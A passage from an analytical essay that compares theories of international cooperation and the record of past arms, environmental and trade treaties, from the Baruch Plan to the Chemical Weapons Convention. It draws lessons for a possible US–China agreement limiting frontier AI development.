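The usual objection is that military affairs don't allow for many rounds. Mearsheimer points out that a single betrayal could bring a defeat from which the victim never recovers. In the example, if successful cheating were worth 45 instead of 5, the agreement would fail even if the victim discovered it after one round. The success of an AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether a few months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage or only a better product.

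Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that information is especially valuable in security, because a government that knows little about its rival plans for the worst. They extend the point to relative gains, since an organisation can report how the benefits are divided and help states even them out over time. When several agreements would be better than none but each side prefers a different one, an organisation can also help by making one option the obvious choice. They concede that institutions will not matter if only two states exist and their interests are completely opposed. The United States and China are nearly alone at the frontier of AI, but their interests are not completely opposed if both governments would lose from a system that nobody controls.

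Keohane and Martin also ask why governments spend money and prestige on institutions that supposedly do nothing. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat, but five years later it was preparing to expand. Ruggie (1995) adds that American policymakers pursued the United Nations, NATO and European unification after the Second World War despite realists' objections. This is a fair challenge to the claim that institutions have no effect, but weaker evidence that they restrain powerful states, since a government might invest in an institution because it constrains other states.

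Both sides agree that they need evidence of cooperation that would not have happened without the institution, but they read the same case differently. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain persuaded reluctant members of the European Community to keep up sanctions against Argentina in return for concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer thinks Britain could have struck those bargains without the Community. Keohane and Martin answer that countries outside it moved more slowly, with the United States waiting until fighting had broken out and Japan taking only minor steps after that.

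Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which Keohane and Martin also cite, is more persuasive because it compares rules within one field. States' compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules about which tanks ships could use dramatically reduced deliberate discharges. Inspectors can examine a tank in port more easily than they can catch a ship dumping oil. An AI agreement might work better with rules about chips and data centres than with promises about how a company uses them.

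### Whether norms change what states want

Realists and institutionalists both treat a state's aims as largely settled before bargaining starts. Constructivists think those aims can change. In a 1998 article on how norms develop, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how campaigners persuade a first group of governments that some practice is wrong. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, others begin to follow because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Eventually officials stop debating the norm and take it for granted.

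On this view, middle powers could influence states that have refused to sign anything. But Finnemore and Sikkink argued that a norm also needs the support of critical states, those whose refusal would defeat its purpose. For frontier AI, the United States and China plainly qualify.

A realist can answer that governments adopt norms when they lose little by doing so. A state with no use for a weapon may sincerely condemn it, but it would have acted the same way if it hadn't. A better test of whether norms change conduct is whether a government gives up something useful when no inspector is watching and no penalty is likely.

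### Compliance and shallow agreements

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states generally keep their treaties, and that when they don't, the cause is often an ambiguous text or a lack of administrative capacity. If they are right, states should respond to most violations with help and clearer rules, since punishment would do little good.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high but reject the conclusion that treaties therefore change what states do. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance may mean only that a treaty is shallow.

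If ten AI companies each already test new models for four weeks before release, a treaty that requires four weeks would get perfect compliance and change nothing. A treaty that requires twelve weeks might persuade only five of them to comply, but average testing time would rise to eight weeks, so it would achieve more despite its worse compliance record. It would also need stronger enforcement, because its members would have more to gain by breaking it. Compliance figures are therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of what members would have done with no treaty.

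### One obligation, two estimates

Such estimates are difficult because states choose which treaties to sign. Two studies of the same rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which oversees the international monetary system, show the difficulty. A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it.

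Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that accepting the rule raises the cost of changing course, because investors have a clear standard by which to judge a government and can take their business elsewhere if it breaks its word. In her analysis of committed countries from 1982 to 1995, a rise of two standard deviations in violations within a region increased the predicted probability that a country there would impose restrictions by 62 percentage points. Countries using IMF credit were more likely than others to violate the rule, even after she allowed for economic conditions, which suggests that markets did more than the IMF to enforce it.

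Large economies broke the rule too. Britain restricted payments from 1967 to 1971, Japan from 1968 to 1970 and Italy from 1975 to 1982, all after accepting the obligation. The United States always complied. Across all countries, though, Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories, after controlling for economic and other measurable differences.

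von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent. Non-signatories did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent. That looks like a very effective treaty.

A treaty with no effect could produce the same gap through selection, if the governments that signed it were already less likely to restrict payments. For example, half of all governments might favour open payments and restrict them one year in four, while the other half restrict them three years in four. If only the first half signed, signatories would restrict payments in 25 per cent of years and non-signatories in 75 per cent. Researchers can control for differences they can measure, such as growth or currency reserves, but a government's commitment to open markets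 is much harder to observe.

The timing supports von Stein's suspicion. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. From then until they signed, their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of existing signatories. The IMF usually urged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so it was admitting governments that already complied.

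Von Stein estimated three linked equations, one for whether a country signs, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among non-signatories. Linking them allowed her to account for unobserved factors that affect both signing and the use of restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that the unobserved factors that inclined them to sign also inclined them to leave payments free. For non-signatories it was −0.34, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. She concludes that the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain countries.

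Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their promise later. They also criticise von Stein's method for relying on strong assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed, and argue that selection bias explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

The statistical dispute doesn't change the timing, which is enough to show that a simple comparison of members with non-members exaggerates a treaty's effect. But the timing doesn't show that the IMF was powerless. In annual consultations before governments signed, its staff pressed them to lift restrictions, and neither estimate of the signature's effect captures what those consultations may have achieved. An AI body could similarly influence a government through years of technical talks, and the eventual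 treaty might then add little. Anyone evaluating such a body would need to know how developers behaved well before their governments signed, and later when compliance became expensive.

### The wider record of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed quantitative evaluations of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that, over a ten-year project, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects.

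That result makes the IMF dispute more troubling, since Article VIII concerns trade and finance, where treaties do best. Their success there is consistent with Simmons's explanation, because companies and investors can punish a government without waiting for other governments to act. AI agreements that govern access to markets might share this advantage, but it is less likely for those that limit a technology governments regard as a source of military power.

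In the review, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results in fields such as the environment and human rights. This favours Downs and colleagues over the view that violations mostly call for help and clarification. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to consider enforcement mechanisms. Where treaties did work, Hoffman and colleagues found that socialisation and norms explained more than longer-term legal processes, which gives constructivists some support.

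The average result across treaties should not decide the case for an AI treaty, however, because the treaties that researchers have managed to evaluate are unlikely to be a representative sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. A treaty can also fail because its members lack money or staff, which is a different problem from a superpower's refusal to cooperate.

### What each theory predicts about AI

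Writers on AI governance use many of these ideas, often without the labels. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman includes a measure of how much each team would hate its rival winning, which is close to a measure of relative gains. Qian's interviews fit realism even better, because if security depends on being as far ahead as possible, officials in Washington will struggle to name a lead that is large enough. Proposals to share the winner's prize are meant to reduce the fear of a rival winning.

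Finke would have states give four months' notice before withdrawing, which follows the institutionalist idea that early warning protects states from betrayal. Proposals to verify compliance through chips also rely on information to provide this protection. The expectation that other states would join a trade scheme led by the United States and China is closer to hegemonic stability theory, but with two dominant states instead of one.

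The theories make different predictions about an AI agreement, and each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The United States and China accept only limits that preserve the balance between them, and abandon them when the balance shifts | Either country keeps a costly limit after the limit has begun to favour its rival |
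| Hegemonic stability | An arrangement lasts while a dominant state pays for it or enforces it | A small group keeps an effective arrangement going after the dominant state leaves |
| Institutionalism | The same states show more restraint when they have inspections, regular meetings and linked bargains | Better information and repeated dealings make no difference to what they do |
| Constructivism | Governments come to reject some uses of AI even when those uses would benefit them and nobody is checking | Conduct changes only where states face inspection or penalties |

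A joint statement that requires no one to give anything up is consistent with every row of the table, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A US–China dialogue would be better evidence if it led either government to accept a delay it had previously refused. For agreements among middle powers, the most informative evidence would be American or Chinese developers changing what they do after such an agreement takes effect, provided the change had not already begun and their own governments had not already required it.

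## Earlier treaties with and without the major powers

Over the past eighty years, the leading states joined some treaties and stayed out of others. Comparing the results gives some evidence about whether an AI agreement needs the United States and China. The comparison is rough because states chose which treaties to join and because the treaties restricted very different things, from atomic bombs to carbon dioxide.

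| Agreement | Leading states' participation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | The United States proposed it, the Soviet Union refused | Never adopted |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain from the start, France and China from 1992 | In force since 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | United States and China signed but never ratified, Russia revoked its ratification | Not in force |
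| Landmine ban (1997) | United States, Russia and China outside | In force since 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | United States signed but never ratified, China joined without a target | Took effect in 2005, last targets ended in 2020 |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | United States, Russia and China outside | In force since 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | All nine nuclear-armed states outside | In force since 2021 |

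### Two rivals at the core

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect member countries. Permanent members of the Security Council could not have used their vetoes to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

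Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last bomb was gone, American engineers would have known how to build more. A government concerned with its position relative to its rival had good reason to refuse. Perhaps no timetable would have worked, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and had spies inside the American one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A limit on AI could lead to the same dispute over who goes first if the country that is behind had to stop before the leader gave anything up.

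The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required much less of the superpowers. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let inspectors check their civilian reactors. In return, the nuclear powers offered help with civilian nuclear energy and promised, as H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) summarises it, to move credibly towards disarmament. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other states.

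Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the nuclear nonproliferation regime is partly a bargain and partly a cartel. Most states accept the bargain voluntarily, but some comply only under pressure, and the pressure works only if the superpowers collude. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they had a reason to collude because early experience had taught them how badly new nuclear powers could disrupt their alliances. The bargain made collusion worthwhile by reducing the number of states they had to coerce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superpowers gain 10 from stopping the spread of the bomb and lose 1 for each state they coerce. If they had to coerce thirty states, they would lose more than they gained. If the bargain satisfied twenty-five of those states, they would have to coerce only five and would gain more than they lost.

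South Africa is an example of the collusion between the superpowers. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that it had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from both superpowers and several European governments led South Africa to abandon the site. But South Africa continued its programme and built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991.

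More than thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today, including the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. Other causes also played a part. West Germany and Japan had American protection, bombs were expensive, and some governments that signed had no interest in having one. The Cold War was also unusual in that two states could put pressure on almost all the others.

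France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, so it operated for 22 years without two of the five recognised nuclear powers. France had announced in 1968 that it would act as if it were a member. China at first denounced the treaty and, by many later accounts, helped Pakistan with its bomb in the early 1980s. China's participation was therefore helpful, but the treaty could work without it. It is hard to imagine the treaty working if either superpower had stayed out.

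The NPT did far less to limit the superpowers' own weapons. The world's stock of warheads kept growing after 1970 and peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986. A similar AI treaty could keep newcomers away from the frontier while American and Chinese developers, who account for most of the present risk, continued their work.

### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, military and civilian. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum that negotiated the text, that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a clause of this kind because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free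 to start, but the clause also lets India, or any other state on the list, keep the treaty from taking effect. India refused to sign and blocked consensus in the forum, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in September 2026, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued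 that a ban would make it harder to modernise the American arsenal and that other countries could cheat undetected.

Most states stopped testing nuclear weapons even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. India and Pakistan have not signed the treaty, but neither has tested since 1998.

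The treaty can't explain all of this restraint, because much of it came before negotiations began. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in 1992. As with the IMF's Article VIII, some of the most important states changed their conduct before they wrote the rule. France and China are better evidence that the treaty had an effect. Both carried out a last series of tests during the talks and stopped in 1996, as one would expect of governments that saw a deadline coming.

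Self-interest explains much of what happened later. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so American scientists have more data for the computer simulations that have replaced explosions. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that other countries would follow if the United States resumed testing and would use the chance to catch up. Russia makes its restraint conditional on that of other countries. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia's envoy to the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna promised a proportionate response to any foreign test and called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

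That kind of reciprocity needs reliable information, which the treaty already helps provide although it is not in force. Its organisation is building a network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian journalist Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network is more than 90 per cent ready and that all 188 signatories can use its data. Russia hosts 32 of the sites. It finished the last of them in 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, and still sends the readings to the organisation in Vienna. Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, but about 250 experts were rehearsing such a visit in Namibia when Floyd gave the interview.

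The arrangement seemed at risk in October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for explosions, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that none had taken place eleven months later. Trump had accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Such an accusation is hard to settle without inspections if the alleged explosion is very small.

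### Bans without the major powers

The landmine ban covers anti-personnel mines, the kind that a victim sets off. Members may not use, stockpile, produce or transfer them, and must clear the mines already in their soil. Canada, Norway and other middle powers worked with campaigners to negotiate the ban outside the forums where a major power could have blocked it. President Clinton had championed a ban early on but kept the United States out, arguing that its forces still needed mines in Korea.

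For many years the United States nevertheless behaved much like a member. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) reports that the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, transferred none before 2024, and paid more than any other country for clearing them. It showed this restraint even though the Pentagon considers mines useful and no inspector or penalty enforced it. Constructivists would predict this sort of behaviour.

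There are reasons to doubt that the 1997 mine ban treaty restrained the United States. The country broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines when it sent them to Ukraine in 2024, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. The moratorium therefore began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the campaign against mines may have caused both. The United States also kept an exception for the Korean peninsula, where it most expected to need mines.

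US landmine policy has changed with the presidency since 2014. The Obama administration gave up producing landmines, and gave up using them outside Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. The first Trump administration cancelled those limits because, the White House said, they could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". Biden restored most of them in 2022 and then made an exception for Ukraine. In December 2025 the second Trump administration dropped them again. The text of the Mine Ban Treaty stayed the same throughout, so it can't account for these changes.

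The memorandum that ended Biden's policy (Department of War, 2025) removed all geographic limits on the use of mines and let regional commanders authorise it. But it kept the one restriction that has survived every change in policy, a commitment to use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. The memorandum presents this commitment as stricter in some respects than the Amended Mines Protocol, a 1996 agreement that regulates mines without banning them and that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted. In the American case, the weaker agreement that included the major powers therefore seems to have had the more lasting effect. The Russian case is much less encouraging, since Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine.

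In March 2026, people near the Iranian city of Shiraz photographed mines that four munitions experts identified as American, apparently the first that US forces had used in more than two decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They were anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty doesn't ban. Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by anti-landmine campaigners, lists the United States only as a possible new user of banned mines.

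The landmine treaty faced a harder test when its own members began to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland early in 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine, which has no right to withdraw while it is at war, declared its membership suspended and is making and using mines. The other members rejected the suspension but cannot enforce that decision.

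The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. But most of the states that stayed don't face an invasion by a neighbour that uses mines, so staying is less risky for them. Russia, which is outside the treaty, acted in ways that made membership riskier for its neighbours, and most of those that were members left.

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, which are not members of the mine ban treaty, account for half of the total, based on country figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Some of the Syrian casualties were refugees returning to old battlefields, so the yearly count is a poor measure of whether governments are obeying the ban now.

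The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area, came about in the same way a decade later. The United States did not join and sent such weapons to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania withdrew in 2025. Yet in March 2026 the admiral in charge of American forces in the Middle East condemned Iran's use of cluster munitions against Israel, calling them inherently indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) points out that this contradicts his own government's policy, and suggests that military opinion may be shifting. But an officer can condemn an enemy's weapons without giving up any of his own, so a decision to destroy American stocks would be much better evidence of a shift.

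The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is the clearest example of a treaty without the states that matter most. More than seventy states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so members comply by continuing as they were. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* reports that the treaty has gained members more slowly than the conventions on biological and chemical weapons did, but has recently kept pace with the biological convention and the NPT at the same age. A stronger argument against the treaty than its slow growth is that no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it, though supporters expect stigma to change that and the treaty is only a few years old.

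### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent, so after President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries could bring it into force only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Because the threshold was based on shares of emissions, the treaty could take effect without the United States, which a rule requiring ratification by a list of named major emitters would have prevented. The threshold also gave Russia a strong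 bargaining position.

The countries that remained bound by their Kyoto Protocol targets met them, some by buying credits from other countries. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew. Compliance was good partly because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed with their economies in the 1990s, and the 2008 recession lowered emissions elsewhere.

In 2017 Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes with the synthetic control method. They compared each country that had a target with a weighted average of countries without targets, chosen so that its past emissions closely matched the country's own. If the country's emissions later fell below this average, the gap was the estimated effect. They found very little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions. In 2019 Nada Maamoun used a generalised version of the method,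 which estimates the effect for all the countries together and allows for shocks that affect them differently. She found that emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the treaty.

The two results are compatible to some extent, since a modest average effect can be hard to detect one country at a time. Both also depend on the assumption that the treaty does not affect countries outside it. Suppose a member and its twin would each have emitted 100. The member's emissions fall to 95, partly because factories emitting 2 units move to the countries in the twin, whose emissions rise to 102. The estimated reduction is then 7, although the world's emissions have fallen by only 3. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found signs of such leakage in 2012. They estimated that countries with targets emitted about 7 per cent less at home, but that the emissions from everything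 they consumed, including imports, did not fall.

Even if Maamoun's estimate of a 7 per cent cut is right and no emissions moved to countries without targets, Kyoto had little effect on global emissions. If the countries with targets produced a quarter of the global total, the cut would lower that total by less than 2 per cent. China, which had no target, more than doubled its emissions between 2000 and 2010. Kyoto could take effect without the United States and probably changed what some members did, but it could do little about global emissions because it did not limit the largest emitters.

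### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a mine can be photographed where it lies, but AI training is only partly visible. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites or from its electricity supplier, but nobody outside can see whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In this respect AI is closer to the nuclear reactors that the NPT covers, which outside observers can find but need inspectors to learn how they are being used. Finke assumes that members of an AI treaty might have no reliable way to predict or prevent a rise in a non-member's computing power. The test ban's monitoring network would be a poor model for AI, except perhaps for the way rival governments share its data.

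AI also develops faster than any of these treaties did. France and China took 24 years to join the NPT, and Kyoto took more than seven to come into force. A state may leave the test ban after six months' notice (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026), and the landmine ban has the same period. Six months is nearly as long as the average American lead over China in AI. The four months that Finke proposes would be fairly short by past standards, since about seven in ten of 86 earlier agreements required at least that much notice. A cap on training compute would also permit more capable models each year as methods and data improve, whereas a ban on nuclear explosions covers the same thing now as in 1996. However, governments can restrain themselves without a treaty. The Soviet and American pauses in testing began as unilateral decisions, and each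 side could see that the other was keeping to its own.

AI probably differs most from landmines and nuclear explosions in its civilian value. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces loses by giving those up, whereas businesses, hospitals and universities use the same AI models that worry security officials. Finke describes AI as combining the catastrophic risk of nuclear and biological weapons with the lost income that makes environmental treaties expensive. The landmine ban is an easier case than AI because mines have no civilian market and no government expects them to decide who leads the world. Even so, the major powers stayed out of the ban, and several members left when they felt threatened.

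Because nuclear technology is dual-use, a state caught seeking the bomb can claim that its programme was peaceful all along. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that such a claim makes it easier for the state to give way, because its leaders avoid public humiliation. A government caught exceeding a limit on AI training could likewise say that the project was commercial and shut it down. But the same excuse would also help it delay inspectors while the training continued, and a delay of a few months would be far more valuable in AI than in most nuclear programmes.

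The NPT's members accepted inspections that no earlier treaty had imposed, which Finke attributes to their strong fear of nuclear war. He assumes that governments ready to negotiate a limit on AI would feel a similar fear, and cites a 2023 statement in which leading AI figures from the United States and China compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. But its signers were mostly scientists and executives. Governments in 1968 remembered Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and no AI system has yet caused anything comparable.

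## What industry support did for earlier treaties

Most of the treaties compared so far restrict things that governments own or buy. Frontier AI is a commercial product, so treaties that affected a large private industry are also relevant. Chemical companies eventually supported the ozone treaty of 1987 and the ban on chemical weapons of 1993. Drug companies resisted inspections under a planned protocol on biological weapons, and cigarette makers fought the tobacco convention of 2003.

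The order of events gives some idea of whether industry support helped to cause a treaty. If companies changed sides before governments committed to it, their support may have helped. If they changed sides because they expected a rule, their support was partly a result of the politics. If a treaty achieved its purpose despite an industry's opposition, it did not need that industry's support.

### The ozone treaty

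Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The treaty has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

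To take effect, the treaty needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, so the treaty could take effect without any developing country, but not if states with more than a third of consumption held back. Because it did not require any particular state to ratify, no small consumer had the kind of veto that has blocked the nuclear test ban.

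Trade rules put countries that stayed outside the treaty at a disadvantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and they threatened to ban goods made with CFCs as well. The treaty text printed by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 units and exported 20 to a non-member then had a consumption of 100 instead of 80, so its manufacturers had to sell less at home to keep that customer.

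DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fought regulation for years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how an earlier, one-sided rule had hurt the company. In the late 1970s American consumers and then the US government turned against CFC spray cans, while European companies kept selling them. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, and overcapacity kept the real price of CFCs flat for more than a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit.

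Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change mainly to DuPont's commercial interests, together with alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill to make them. Customers had little reason to resist, because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But few would switch while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create a market for substitutes. DuPont also preferred the treaty's 50 per cent cut to a faster phase-out under American law, and it supported the treaty after US officials assured it that European rivals would gain no advantage.

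In a stronger version of this account, the substitutes already existed. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

*Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson 2003), a history of the treaty, gives reason to think that regulation came first. Parson reports that manufacturers began research on substitutes in the late 1970s but dropped it around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new rules. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but nobody had worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment to them.

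Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, used patents to test whether invention came before or after the 1987 treaty. She compared 14 possible substitutes with air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before the treaty, few patents mentioned the substitutes, and the number was not growing. Afterwards it rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group. The synthetic control method gave a smaller but still large estimate of 135 per cent. The rise was gradual, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would probably have rushed to patent those as soon as governments signed.

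Neither the treaty nor the American CFC rules that companies were expecting covered the other pollutants, so her patent comparison cannot show how much of the research the treaty itself caused.

In both accounts, DuPont had promising chemicals that it could not sell until governments acted, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. The spending figures in Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) fit this reading. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, revived the programme in 1986 before the treaty existed, and committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The prospect of regulation persuaded DuPont to support a treaty, its support made the treaty easier to agree, and the treaty gave the whole industry a reason to invest. Industry support did not have to be unanimous. The French producer Atochem opposed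 the treaty until the end of the negotiations and accepted it only after governments had signed.

Innovation also changed what governments were willing to accept. In the earlier example of ten states, restraint cost each state 7 and brought it a benefit of 3, so no state would act alone. If a modest first treaty led companies to invent something that cut the cost to 2.5, every state would restrain itself even without a treaty. Dugoua makes a similar argument with a formal model. She reads the ozone treaty as a small but binding first step that lowered the expected cost of the further steps members took in 1990 and 1992.

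The producers did not get everything they wanted. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether, instead of waiting for DuPont's product, and Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs. But the producers influenced which chemicals replaced CFCs. They favoured close relatives of CFCs. Some of these also damaged ozone, though less severely, and others warmed the climate. Falkner writes that officials in North America and Europe wanted substitutes quickly and largely ignored warnings about both groups. Governments later had to restrict these chemicals too.

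### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention threatened few commercial sales, since American chemical companies did not make chemical weapons. The companies worried instead that inspectors might learn their manufacturing secrets. Inspectors have to visit civilian plants because many ingredients of medicines and pesticides can also be used to make weapons.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main lobby, worked on this problem with successive governments for about twenty years. Its president, Frederick Webber, said at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), that protecting confidential business information had been the industry's top priority. Companies helped draft the rules for inspections and record-keeping, then tested them repeatedly. Commerce Department officials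 revised the reporting forms after testing them with companies.

The resulting rules sort chemicals into three lists by how directly they lead to a weapon and how much ordinary use they have. Senator Joseph Biden told the hearing that 11 American facilities fell under the strictest list, fewer than 35 under the next and about 100 under the third, which covers only plants that handle more than 30 tons a year. Before routine inspections, the government and the treaty's inspectorate negotiate an agreement for each plant that sets out where inspectors may go and what they may see. Any member can also ask for a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. The host government then negotiates access to particular places and records under a procedure called managed access.

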